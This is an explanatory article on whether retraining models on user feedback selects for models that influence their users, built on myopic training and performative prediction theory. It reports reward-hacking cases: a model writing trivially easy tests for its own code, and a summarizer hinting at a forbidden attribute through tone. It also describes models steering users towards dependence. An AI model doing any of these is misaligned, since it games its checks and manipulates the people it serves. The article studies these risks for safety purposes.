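# Does repeated retraining on user feedback select for models that influence later feedback?

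## Short-sighted training and the cycle around it

Myopic, or short-sighted, training is a machine learning method that scores each of a model's outputs only by its immediate feedback and ignores later effects. For example, a person reads one reply from a chatbot and rates it, and training then adjusts the chatbot's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards replies with higher ratings. The reply's effect on that person over the following month doesn't count. Some AI safety researchers propose myopic training as a defence against manipulation, because it doesn't reward a model for changing its raters now to get better ratings later. But companies rarely train a model only once. They release it, its users change, and the users' reactions become training data for the next version. The question is whether this cycle restores the long-term incentive that myopic training removed.

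### What short-sighted training removes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does. In the ordinary form, training favours behaviour that maximizes the sum of present and future rewards,

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves only r_t.

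In an invented example, an assistant gives each user one piece of advice a day, and the user rates it out of ten. The assistant can either explain the considerations and leave the choice to the user, or make the decision itself. A new user rates an explanation 7.0 and a decision 6.8. But a decision also makes the user more dependent on the assistant, which raises the next day's rating by a full point, whatever the answer contains. Under myopic training, only the current rating counts, so deciding scores 0.2 lower every time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with discount factor γ, deciding loses 0.2 today and gains γ × 1 from tomorrow's rating, so it scores higher overall whenever γ is above 0.2.

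Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked out the defence in detail in *MONA* (2025). Their target is reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward although the designers would not want it. In a single-step hack, one bad action is enough to earn the reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that work together, such as making users dependent and then collecting better ratings from them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopically trained agent has no "control incentive" over later states or rewards, meaning that it could not raise the score it trains on even if it could set those states and rewards directly. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all of them.

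In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopically trained model had exactly the same reward function at each step, but it scored lower on the measured reward and wrote better code.

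Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this protection has limits. Flattery takes only a single action, so myopic training rewards a flattering reply as readily as a good one. It also makes the model less capable, because the model will not learn excellent strategies whose value nobody could foresee. To get useful long-range behaviour at all, they add to the immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will prove. They require the overseer to make this estimate in advance, never from observed outcomes.

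Another of their experiments shows why they insist on this. A model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, in a dataset where nationality predicted the right decision. When the researchers scored each summary by having a second, frozen model decide on the loan and checking the result, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The training was myopic throughout, but the feedback depended on the second model's later decision. Ratings from a live product raise a similar worry, because last month's advice may have affected the person who rates today's.

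How much influence a short horizon prevents also depends on how long the influence takes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that an agent trained with a horizon shorter than N steps cannot carry out, during training, any influence that needs N steps. Influence can also mean giving up reward, like the 0.2 points that deciding forgoes, and a short horizon leaves less time to make up the loss. The paper argues that shortening the horizon removes only some of the ways to influence.

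### One turn of the cycle

All of this concerns a single training run. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on existing human text *consequence-blind* because nothing the model outputs can alter the text it learns from. The model may well have to look ahead, as it must to predict a good chess move, but training does not push it to make the future easier to predict. The essay adds that consequence-blindness partly breaks down once models have influenced the training data. In the deployment-retraining cycle, they influence it every round.

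A round begins when a provider, the company that runs the assistant, releases a version. Users rate its answers, keep using it or leave, and change in the meantime. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the result auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. The mix of users may change, as when people who dislike being told what to do abandon the assistant, or the same users may respond differently, as when those who stay grow dependent on it. Neither change is bad in itself. For example, a collision warning system changes its own data when it prevents the collisions it predicts.

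The dependent users here are hypothetical, but theorists are studying the two-way influence between models and users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, the picks train the next model, and exposure to the outputs gradually changes what users like.

Next the provider logs what happened, and the ratings can mislead if the log leaves out users' recent history. Suppose half the users have a version that always decides and the other half a version that always explains. From the second day on, decisions average 7.8 and explanations 7.0, although every user would have rated an explanation 0.2 higher than a decision on any given day. Decisions average higher because receiving a decision the day before makes users more dependent, which adds a point to today's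 rating. If the provider had instead chosen at random between explaining and deciding for each answer, dependence would have spread evenly over both, and explanations would have averaged 7.5 and decisions 7.3. A provider can correct for the difference in dependence if it records each user's recent history, but not if it logs only answers and ratings.

The provider can then train the next version from the last version's parameters, or go back to an original model and train that on the new data. The choice matters because a habit can pass between versions through inherited parameters as well as through data, and going back to the original model leaves only the data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) simulates both options, with a model that starts with a planted trait and goes through repeated rounds of training on preferences for recent outputs.

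Finally, someone decides which version to ship, usually based at least partly on an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions. In the example, the result depends on how long the test runs. After one day, explaining wins, 7.0 to 6.8. After thirty days, deciding wins, with an average of nearly 7.8 against 7.0. Random assignment makes the comparison fair in that the groups start out alike, but the difference between them then includes each version's effects on its users.

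Recommender systems already run much of this cycle. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender whose developers could train directly on large-scale user feedback to its own output only after they had fully deployed it. In their A/B tests, training on this feedback raised watch time by 0.610% and time spent in the app by 0.299%. Training on a reward model (a second model that stands in for the users' reactions) raised them by 0.537% and 0.269%. The developers preferred real feedback partly because a reward model is open to reward hacking. That is a reasonable motive, but watch time alone can't show whether the recommendations got better or the users changed in ways that made them watch more.

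Researchers describe this arrangement as two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts one model's parameters, here by training on logged ratings. The outer loop selects which models or settings to keep, based on results over a longer period. An algorithm or a product team with a dashboard can run the outer loop. Because it compares results that build up over time, it can be far-sighted even when every inner loop is short-sighted. A provider that retrains on schedule and releases every resulting model has the inner loop but no selection between versions.

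### Having an effect and having an incentive

The claim that training rewards an assistant for making its users dependent is much stronger than the claim that the assistant makes its users dependent and their ratings go up. The two are easy to confuse, and Krueger and colleagues provide terms for distinguishing them.

An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. In the example, the incentive to foster dependence is present because a user who gets decisions every day eventually gives higher ratings than one who gets explanations. An incentive is *revealed* if the training process would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Myopic training on comparisons between similar users keeps the incentive hidden, since each comparison captures only the loss of 0.2. An incentive is *pursued* if the model performs the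 behaviour. A model may not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it is too weak to work out which answers create dependence, or because another way of raising ratings is easier to learn.

Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive does not rule out the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. They add that a model can lack an incentive to change people's preferences without having one to preserve them. They consider this an advantage in many cases, since people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument. But it makes real products harder to diagnose, because dependence among users does not prove that training rewarded it.

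A model's effect on its users can sustain itself even when training gives the model no incentive to produce it. This happens if we change the example so that dependence changes which answers users prefer instead of raising every rating, and a dependent user rates a decision 8.0 and an explanation only 6.5. A version that decides keeps its users dependent, so their ratings favour decisions, and myopic retraining on those ratings produces another version that decides. A version that explains keeps its users independent, and they still rate explanations higher, at 7.0 against 6.8, so retraining produces another version that explains. Which of the two the provider ends up with depends on where it started. Training never rewards the change in the users, because the same ratings would have reinforced deciding just as strongly if the users had been dependent all along.

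Wei and colleagues derive a similar result mathematically for an idealized training loop. When training uses only outputs that users have picked, the loop amplifies early biases until whichever output began with an advantage dominates. Adding outside reference data can change this outcome. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) takes a different view, arguing that retraining tends to find factors in outcomes that do not depend on the model, even when those factors are weak compared with the model's own influence.

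### Three routes, and a different claim

There are three ways the cycle might favour models that influence later feedback. Plain retraining might settle at what the theory calls a stable point, where the model and its users confirm each other. Choosing between versions by their long-run results might favour a version because it changed its users, even though the provider trained every version myopically. And myopic training on logged data might credit present behaviour with the effects of past behaviour, as in the log where decisions averaged 7.8, and so learn from an influence it was supposed to ignore. Krueger and colleagues proposed the second and third as separate mechanisms to explain the results of their toy experiments with an outer loop.

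None of the routes requires a model that thinks about its successors. The claim that a model plans across versions, answering today in a way meant to shape the next version, is separate and needs different evidence. Myopic training does not strictly rule out such a model. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, using the example of a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned just as it does, it may conclude that if it presses, its predecessor pressed too, and it will lose 10 points now. It then doesn't press, even though it has no concern for the future. An agent unsure which episode it is in may also choose not to press.

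Such arguments depend on what a model represents and how it reasons, which ratings alone cannot show. The advice assistant's deciding version needs no such reasoning. It can rely on a fixed habit of phrasing, without representing next month's users or any later version. A provider that keeps whichever version scores better over thirty days will still keep it.

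## A biased coin: what plain retraining converges to

The simplest form of the deployment-retraining cycle is plain retraining, without selection between versions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) began the mathematical study of this process. It calls a prediction *performative* if it affects the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. One of the paper's examples, about a biased coin, can be solved by hand and shows what retraining does and doesn't reward.

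### A coin that responds to its forecast

Each coin has a visible mark X, which is either +1 or −1, and lands heads (Y = 1) or tails (Y = 0). A model sees the mark and forecasts heads with probability

1/2 + θX

Here θ is the model's only parameter. At θ = 0 the model forecasts 50% for every coin. As θ rises, it forecasts heads more confidently for coins marked +1 and tails more confidently for coins marked −1. The true probability of heads is

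1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence on the coin. Let both be 0.2. A coin marked +1 then lands heads 70% of the time if the model forecasts 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true probability. Coins marked −1 behave the same way with heads and tails swapped, so we only need to follow the coins marked +1.

The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameter θ. In this case the data are marks and outcomes. The model's loss on one coin is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast, and its *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

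PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Z is one example (a mark and an outcome), ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over the distribution written beneath it. In ordinary machine learning, θ appears only in the loss, but here it also appears in the distribution because changing the model changes the coins.

### Retraining on the last version's data

The provider doesn't know ε, and may not know that the coins respond to forecasts at all. It uses *repeated risk minimization*, which means that it trains each version to minimize loss on the data produced under the previous version and treats those data as fixed:

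θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

With squared loss, the best forecast for a fixed set of coins is the frequency of heads among them. Under version θ_t, coins marked +1 land heads with frequency 0.5 + μ + εθ_t, so the next version has

θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t

Suppose the provider starts at θ = 0. The model forecasts 50%, the coins land heads 70% of the time, and retraining gives θ = 0.2. The new model forecasts 70%, which raises the frequency of heads to 74%, so the next version has θ = 0.24. The two versions after that have θ = 0.248 and θ = 0.2496. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to θ = 0.25, where the model forecasts 75% and the coins land heads 75% of the time. This is the *performatively stable point*, a model that retraining on its own data leaves unchanged. In general, solving θ = μ + εθ puts it at θ = μ/(1 − ε).

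During retraining, the models changed the coins from 70% heads to 75%. But if training rewarded this influence, θ would keep rising past 0.25, because a higher θ would give a lower performative risk.

### A better score from a less accurate forecast

To see why, let p be the true probability of heads and q the forecast. The expected squared loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the coin is, and would remain even if the forecast were perfect. The term (p − q)² measures the forecast's inaccuracy. Substituting p = 1/2 + μ + εθ and q = 1/2 + θ, and multiplying out, gives

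PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333 with the numbers used here. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest performative risk *performatively optimal*. It differs from the stable model as follows, for coins marked +1:

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast probability of heads | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| True probability of heads | 0.75 | 0.767 |
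| Loss from the coin's unpredictability | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Loss from the forecast's inaccuracy | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates the probability of heads by almost 7 points, yet it scores better than the stable model. Its overconfident forecasts push the coins a little further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. This lowers the loss by twice as much as the inaccuracy raises it. The stable model would still be more useful to anyone who wants to know how the coins will land.

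If ε were −0.2, so that coins moved away from their forecasts, the optimal model would understate the coins' bias instead. It would have θ = 0.143 and forecast 64.3% for coins that land heads 67.1% of the time, since a more confident forecast would bring the coins closer to 50%. With either sign of ε, the optimal model's forecasts are somewhat inaccurate, but they make the coins easier to predict than accurate forecasts would.

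### The part of the gradient that retraining leaves out

A gradient shows how a loss changes as the parameters change, and training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Because θ appears twice in the performative risk, its gradient has two parts, which Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write as

∇PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [∇ℓ(Z; θ)] + E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ) ∇ log p_θ(Z)]

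where p_θ(Z) is the probability of example Z once the provider has deployed θ. The part containing ∇ℓ holds the data fixed and measures how the loss changes when the forecasts change. The part containing ∇ log p_θ holds the loss on each example fixed and measures how the mix of examples changes. It is negative if raising θ makes examples with a low loss more common. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two ways of reducing performative risk *learning* and *steering*.

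For the coin, the learning part is 2(1 − ε)θ − 2μ and the steering part is −2εθ. At the stable point, θ = 0.25, the learning part is zero and the steering part is −0.1. A slightly higher θ would therefore lower the performative risk, but only by changing the coins. Retraining uses only the learning part, so it stops at 0.25. At θ = 0.333, the learning part is +0.133 and the steering part is −0.133, so they cancel.

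The same split applies to the provider's move from the stable model to the optimal one. If the coins stayed as they were under the stable model, the move would raise the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The coins' response then lowers it by 0.0111, to 0.1833. Retraining never makes this move, because it takes into account the increase but not the reduction. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence the coins is present but not revealed.

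Training each version only partway doesn't change this. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a procedure that takes one gradient step per deployment, again using only the learning part, and show that it converges to the same stable point if the influence is weak enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a variant that updates and redeploys the model after every example, and which also converges to a stable point under similar assumptions. Redeploying more often keeps the data more current but doesn't add the steering part.

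Miller and colleagues point out a less reassuring consequence. Suppose a bank wants to predict defaults accurately but also wants fewer of them, so it adds a penalty to the loss that depends only on the number of defaults. Retraining treats the defaults in its data as fixed, so the penalty is the same for every model it compares, and it converges to the same point as it would without the penalty. We can check this with the coin by subtracting 0.1 from the loss whenever a coin lands on the side its mark favours. The optimal θ rises from 0.333 to 0.35, while retraining still ends at 0.25. By the same logic, if plain retraining were making users dependent, a provider couldn't prevent this by penalizing the amount of dependence in the data. The penalty would have to apply to the model's outputs, or the provider would have to estimate how those outputs change users.

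All of this assumes that each round's data come from one deployed version, whereas the log that made the advice assistant's decisions look better than its explanations mixed data from more than one version.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under three conditions, each with a number attached.

- Joint smoothness: the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times the size of a change in the parameters or in an example.
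- Strong convexity: the loss is bowl-shaped in the parameters, with a curvature of at least γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning.)
- Sensitivity: if two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

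If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, by sensitivity. By smoothness, that difference changes the gradient of the loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this can move its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Retraining both models therefore leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so retraining has a unique stable point, and a model's distance from that point after t rounds is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the starting distance. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is ε itself, 0.2, and each round removed four fifths of the distance.

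Perdomo and colleagues show with counterexamples that none of the conditions can simply be dropped. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best model for any given data is at one end of the range. A model with positive θ produces positive outcomes, for which the best θ is −1. That model produces negative outcomes, for which the best θ is 1, so retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. A stable point exists at 0, but retraining never reaches it from anywhere else. Without joint smoothness, a small change in the data can change the gradient abruptly, and retraining can again alternate between two distant models.

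Sensitivity fails if a small change in the forecast can make the data jump. Suppose everybody attends an event if the forecast turnout is below half, and nobody attends otherwise. Each forecast then produces data that contradict it, so no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Even when the distribution map is sensitive, retraining may move further from a stable point each round if ε reaches γ/β, as with a watch-time predictor that has strong influence.

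The theory also limits how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. Say the distance between them is d. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the stable model's data by at least γd²/2, because the loss is bowl-shaped and the stable model sits at the bottom for those data. The change in the data can recover at most L_zεd, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in an example. The move can only pay if the gain covers the cost, and so

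d ≤ 2L_zε/γ

If we restrict θ to at most 0.5 so that every forecast for the coin is a valid probability, L_z is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

Miller and colleagues show that the provider can lose much more by settling for the stable model than the formula seems to imply, because L_z is often large enough to make the bound useless. In one of their examples, the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, so a model scores well if it pushes the outcome strongly in its own direction. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the models approach 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst available model, even though all the conditions for convergence hold. The bound allows a distance of 1.5 from the stable model, but every available model is within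 1 of it.

Plain retraining moves towards the model that exerts no influence, even where influence would greatly raise the score. This is a strong argument against plain retraining for anyone who wants a high score, but it also suggests that retraining does not select for influence.

This result is less certain to carry over to large neural networks. Their losses aren't strongly convex in their parameters, and Kehrenberg and colleagues report that, without convexity, the available results guarantee only an approximately stationary point, where the learning part of the gradient is small. The standard theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the provider deploys it, so it doesn't cover users who remember earlier models. The evidence is also largely mathematical. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulator built from the credit records of 18,357 people,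 in which loan applicants could change three of ten features to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly, but the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a full distribution map from real deployments.

### Minimizing performative risk directly

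Miller and colleagues treat the distance between the stable and optimal models as a defect. They argue that a developer should anticipate the model's effects on the data, and they propose a two-stage method. In the first stage, the developer deploys many randomly chosen models, records the data that each produces, and fits a formula for how the data depend on the model's parameters. The developer also deploys a neutral model to see the data without influence. In the second stage, the developer uses the formula to simulate the data that any candidate model would produce, and picks the candidate with the lowest predicted performative risk.

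The provider could find out how the coins respond by experimenting with two deployments, if each covered very many coins. With θ = 0, coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time, and with θ = 0.5 they land heads 80% of the time. The provider concludes that μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, puts these into the formula for performative risk, and deploys the θ that minimizes it, 0.333. It has chosen this forecast partly for the response it produces.

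The second stage is easiest if the performative risk has a single lowest point that small downhill steps can reach. A bowl-shaped loss doesn't guarantee this, because the data change with the model. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the distribution map satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. Under this condition, a fixed model's loss on the data produced by a blend of two models is no higher than the same blend of its losses on each model's data. The coin example is consistent with their result, since the coefficient of θ² in its performative risk is 1 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below one half. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) replaces strong convexity with weaker conditions, but its main theorems assume that the optimal model is also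 stable. In the coin example this is true only if ε is zero, so those theorems don't cover the cases where steering the data lowers the performative risk.

Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method on the same credit simulator. Even when applicants responded very weakly, it produced clearly more accurate classifiers than two forms of retraining. It needed a few thousand samples, whereas a more general method that learns only from the measured performance of slightly altered models had not fully converged after a million. The two-stage method had an advantage because the simulated applicants respond exactly as its formula assumes.

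The case for optimizing performative risk directly is that it measures what the provider experiences after deployment, and a stable model can do poorly by that measure. But a provider that adopts this objective has in effect decided to steer people, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. Under this objective, a lower loss is an improvement whether the model got better at predicting people or people became easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a platform can discover what consumers like or push their consumption towards patterns that suit its own objectives. *Performative Power* (2022) similarly distinguishes *ex-ante* optimization, on historical data, from *ex-post* optimization, which also accounts for how people will respond. It argues that a firm with enough influence can use that response to move a population towards data the firm prefers.

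Miller and colleagues mention a student who stops studying after hearing a prediction of a poor exam result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school can tell a student her chance of passing is either 10% or 70%, and that her actual chance becomes whichever figure she hears. Both forecasts are accurate and stable, so retraining keeps whichever one the school started with. The expected squared loss is 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.21 for the high one. Direct optimization therefore picks the low forecast, because the result is easier to predict for a student with a 10% chance of passing than for one with a 70% chance.

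Steering can also benefit people. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so they can give those students extra help. A district could add graduation itself to the objective, and direct optimization would then include the benefit of that help, which plain retraining leaves out. Whether steering helps students depends on the loss, and prediction error alone doesn't measure whether they are better off.

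Steering also makes it harder for a provider to judge its own model. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that affect both their current users and the wider population of potential users. In the worst case they consider, current users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A provider that tested a steering model only on users the model had already steered could greatly overrate it.

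The provider can do all of this without understanding how people respond. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) estimates the effect of people's responses from the differences between nearby deployments, without fitting a model of people. A provider can also find a benefit from steering with a cruder procedure. Suppose it deploys θ = 0.25 on one large group of coins and θ = 0.30 on another, and keeps the version with the lower loss. The version at 0.25 has a loss of 0.1875. The version at 0.30 forecasts 80% for coins that land heads 76% of the time, but its loss is only 0.184, so the provider keeps it. If the provider instead tested both versions on coins that had responded to the 0.25 forecast, the version at 0.30 would have a loss of 0.19, and the provider would keep the version at 0.25.

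## Predicted watch time: retraining when the model's influence is strong

The coins settled down because forecasts affected them only weakly. A recommender system can affect its own data much more strongly, since people mostly watch what it shows them. Moritz Hardt studies strong influence in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* with the example of a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so a higher prediction leads to more watching.

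### Feedback and a penalty that limits it

Let f be the predicted watch time for a video and f* its quality. Once the platform has deployed its predictions, visitors watch the video for an average of

a f* + b f

Here a is the weight of quality, and b is the strength of the feedback, or how many extra minutes of watching each predicted minute causes. Hardt calls f* the *stable signal* because it doesn't depend on the model.

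The platform retrains by minimizing the squared error of its predictions plus a penalty, δf², on large predictions. If visitors watch a video for y minutes on average, the best prediction under this loss is y/(1 + δ). Each round of retraining therefore changes the prediction as follows:

f → (a f* + b f)/(1 + δ)

Suppose a = 1, the video's quality is worth 10 minutes, and the first prediction is 0. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, the next versions predict 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 minutes, approaching 20, or 2f*. With b = 1.5, they predict 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25 minutes, and each increase is 1.5 times the previous one. The formula puts no limit on this growth, but on a real platform it would stop because visitors have limited time. With b still at 1.5, adding a penalty of δ = 3 makes the predictions converge again. They are then 2.5, 3.44 and 3.79 minutes, approaching 4, or 0.4f*.

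In general, retraining converges if the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. One choice Hardt gives is δ = 2b, which is 3 here.

Developers usually add a penalty of this kind, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. Here it weakens the feedback loop, because an extra minute of watching raises the next prediction by only a quarter of a minute. It also makes the predictions too low. At the stable point, the model predicts 4 minutes for a video that people watch for 16. But if b is the same for every video, each stable prediction is the same multiple of the video's quality, so better videos still get higher predictions. A platform that needs only the ranking can replace the penalty by rescaling its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this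 leads to the ranking by quality for any positive b, from almost any starting point.

He concludes that if a click depends 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, retraining will still eventually settle on quality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the stable prediction is indeed f*, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. Suppose one video has a quality of 10 and a first prediction of 0, while another has a quality of 8 and a first prediction of 20. The better video needs 23 rounds to overtake the worse one, or almost two years if the platform retrains monthly.

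The same arithmetic applies to a language model that a provider retrains on a mixture of fresh human text and the model's own output. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and the provider discards older data, the first model's errors shrink by a tenth per round. If the provider instead keeps all the old data in a growing pool, the errors shrink much more slowly. When half of each round's new data is fresh, cutting the errors to a tenth of their current size takes about a hundred times as many rounds as have already passed. When only a tenth is fresh, it takes about ten billion times as many.

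These results need three assumptions:

- The average outcome is a linear function of the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, the log-odds can be linear instead.
- Part of the outcome does not depend on the model at all.
- Every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, however rarely.

In a chat assistant, the reward model comes closest to meeting these assumptions. It predicts users' ratings and so affects which answers the assistant learns to give. But the second assumption is doubtful even for a reward model. Hardt lets the stable signal drift over time, but his proof that early predictions stop mattering compares two histories with the same drift. If earlier versions of an assistant have changed what people value in an answer, the two histories have different signals and the proof no longer applies. The theory also doesn't cover the advice assistant that settled on either deciding or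 explaining, depending on where it started, because a linear response can't produce two separate stable points.

### Measuring the feedback from two updates

The platform can work out b from its own retraining history, without an experiment. Each change in the prediction is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change. In the example with b = 1.5 and δ = 3, the first three predictions are 0, 2.5 and 3.4375, so the changes are 2.5 and 0.9375. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.375, and multiplying that by 1 + δ gives 1.5. The platform can then subtract the feedback from the measured watch time to find how much watch time comes from quality.

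This works only if nothing else changes between updates. Suppose b is 0.5, there is no penalty, and outside events raise interest in the video from 10 minutes to 12 between the two updates. The predictions are then 0, 10 and 17, and the platform calculates a feedback strength of 0.7 instead of 0.5. A chat provider faces this problem constantly, since news, school terms and new users all affect ratings.

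Sampling error also carries over from one round of retraining to the next. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that plain retraining never settles exactly if each round uses the same finite number of examples. In their simplest case, the variance of the model's parameters ends up 1/(1 − b²) times what sampling error in a single round would produce, which is more than five times at b = 0.9. The fluctuations die out if the provider collects more data each round or adds an increasing penalty for moving away from the previous version. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, studied how to calculate confidence intervals when errors carry over between deployments. One of their tests used a system that learns to route requests between language models, where the routing determines which responses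 the system can learn from. Standard intervals ignore the error from earlier deployments, so they can contain the stable point much less often than they should.

### When people are more suggestible about some videos

The ranking by quality depends on b being the same for every video. Hardt also considers feedback that varies between items, as it might if visitors have firm views about some subjects and follow the platform's lead on others. With a = 1 and no penalty, the stable prediction for each video is then

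quality/(1 − b)

with that video's own b. Hardt notes that these predictions need not be proportional to quality. The following comparison is a calculation from his formula, not an example from the paper.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Feedback strength, b | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Stable prediction, no penalty | 5 | 1.5 |
| Watch time, no penalty | 5 | 1.5 |
| Stable prediction, δ = 3 | 0.313 | 0.316 |
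| Watch time, δ = 3 | 1.25 | 1.26 |

If both predictions start at zero, B leads by 1.2 to 1.0 after the first round. A leads by 1.8 to 1.44 after the second, and its lead grows until the predictions settle at 5 for A and 1.5 for B. Retraining ends up ranking the worse video first because predictions have more influence on how long people watch it.

The model had no incentive to promote A. Unlike the coin model, it can't lower its loss by making outcomes more predictable, if predictions change only the average watch time and not its spread. The stable predictions are then correct on average, and the remaining error comes from variation between visitors that no model can reduce. Kabra and Patel prove that the stable and optimal models are the same in this kind of setting. A provider that chose between versions by total watch time would have an incentive to promote A, but retraining leads to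 the same result without that incentive.

The penalty helps here too, since by the same formula any δ above 2.8 puts B ahead of A. But the penalty also cuts the time people spend on A from 5 to 1.25, and a platform that earns money from watch time may not accept that. The platform could instead estimate b for each video from two updates and rank the videos by quality. Those estimates would also show the platform where people are easiest to influence.

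Something similar could happen in a chat assistant if people like a style of answer more as they see more of it, and if this effect is stronger for reassurance than for criticism. Retraining on ratings might then favour reassurance even where users initially found criticism more useful. This depends on how b varies between kinds of answer, which none of these papers measures in conversations.

Regularization does not always reduce steering either. Kabra and Patel also consider predictions that change the spread of the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average watch time is 10 + 0.5f minutes and its standard deviation is 2 + 0.5f, where f is the prediction. Plain retraining settles at a prediction of 20 minutes, where the standard deviation is 12 and the expected squared error is 144. By their formula, a penalty of 0.75 makes retraining settle at 8 minutes. Visitors then watch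 for 14 minutes on average, so the prediction is 6 minutes too low, but the standard deviation falls to 6 and the expected squared error to 72. This model is performatively optimal, and it underpredicts because a lower prediction makes the video less prominent and its watch times more predictable.

To calculate this penalty, the provider needs to know how viewing responds to predictions. Without knowing this, it could still find a good penalty by comparing several on different groups of visitors, as with the two groups of coins.

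### Users who remember earlier versions

So far the data have depended only on the version currently in use. But someone who has used an assistant for a year also has habits from earlier versions. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore replace the distribution map with a *transition map*, in which the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data:

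d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

Here d_t is the distribution of data after people have responded to version θ_t. One of their examples is easy to read as a watch-time problem. Suppose people watch for

1 + ε × (previous watch time) + ε × (predicted watch time)

A retrained model predicts the previous watch time, so the two terms are equal, and each watch time is 2ε times the previous one, plus 1. Retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5. Without the memory term, it would converge for any ε below 1.

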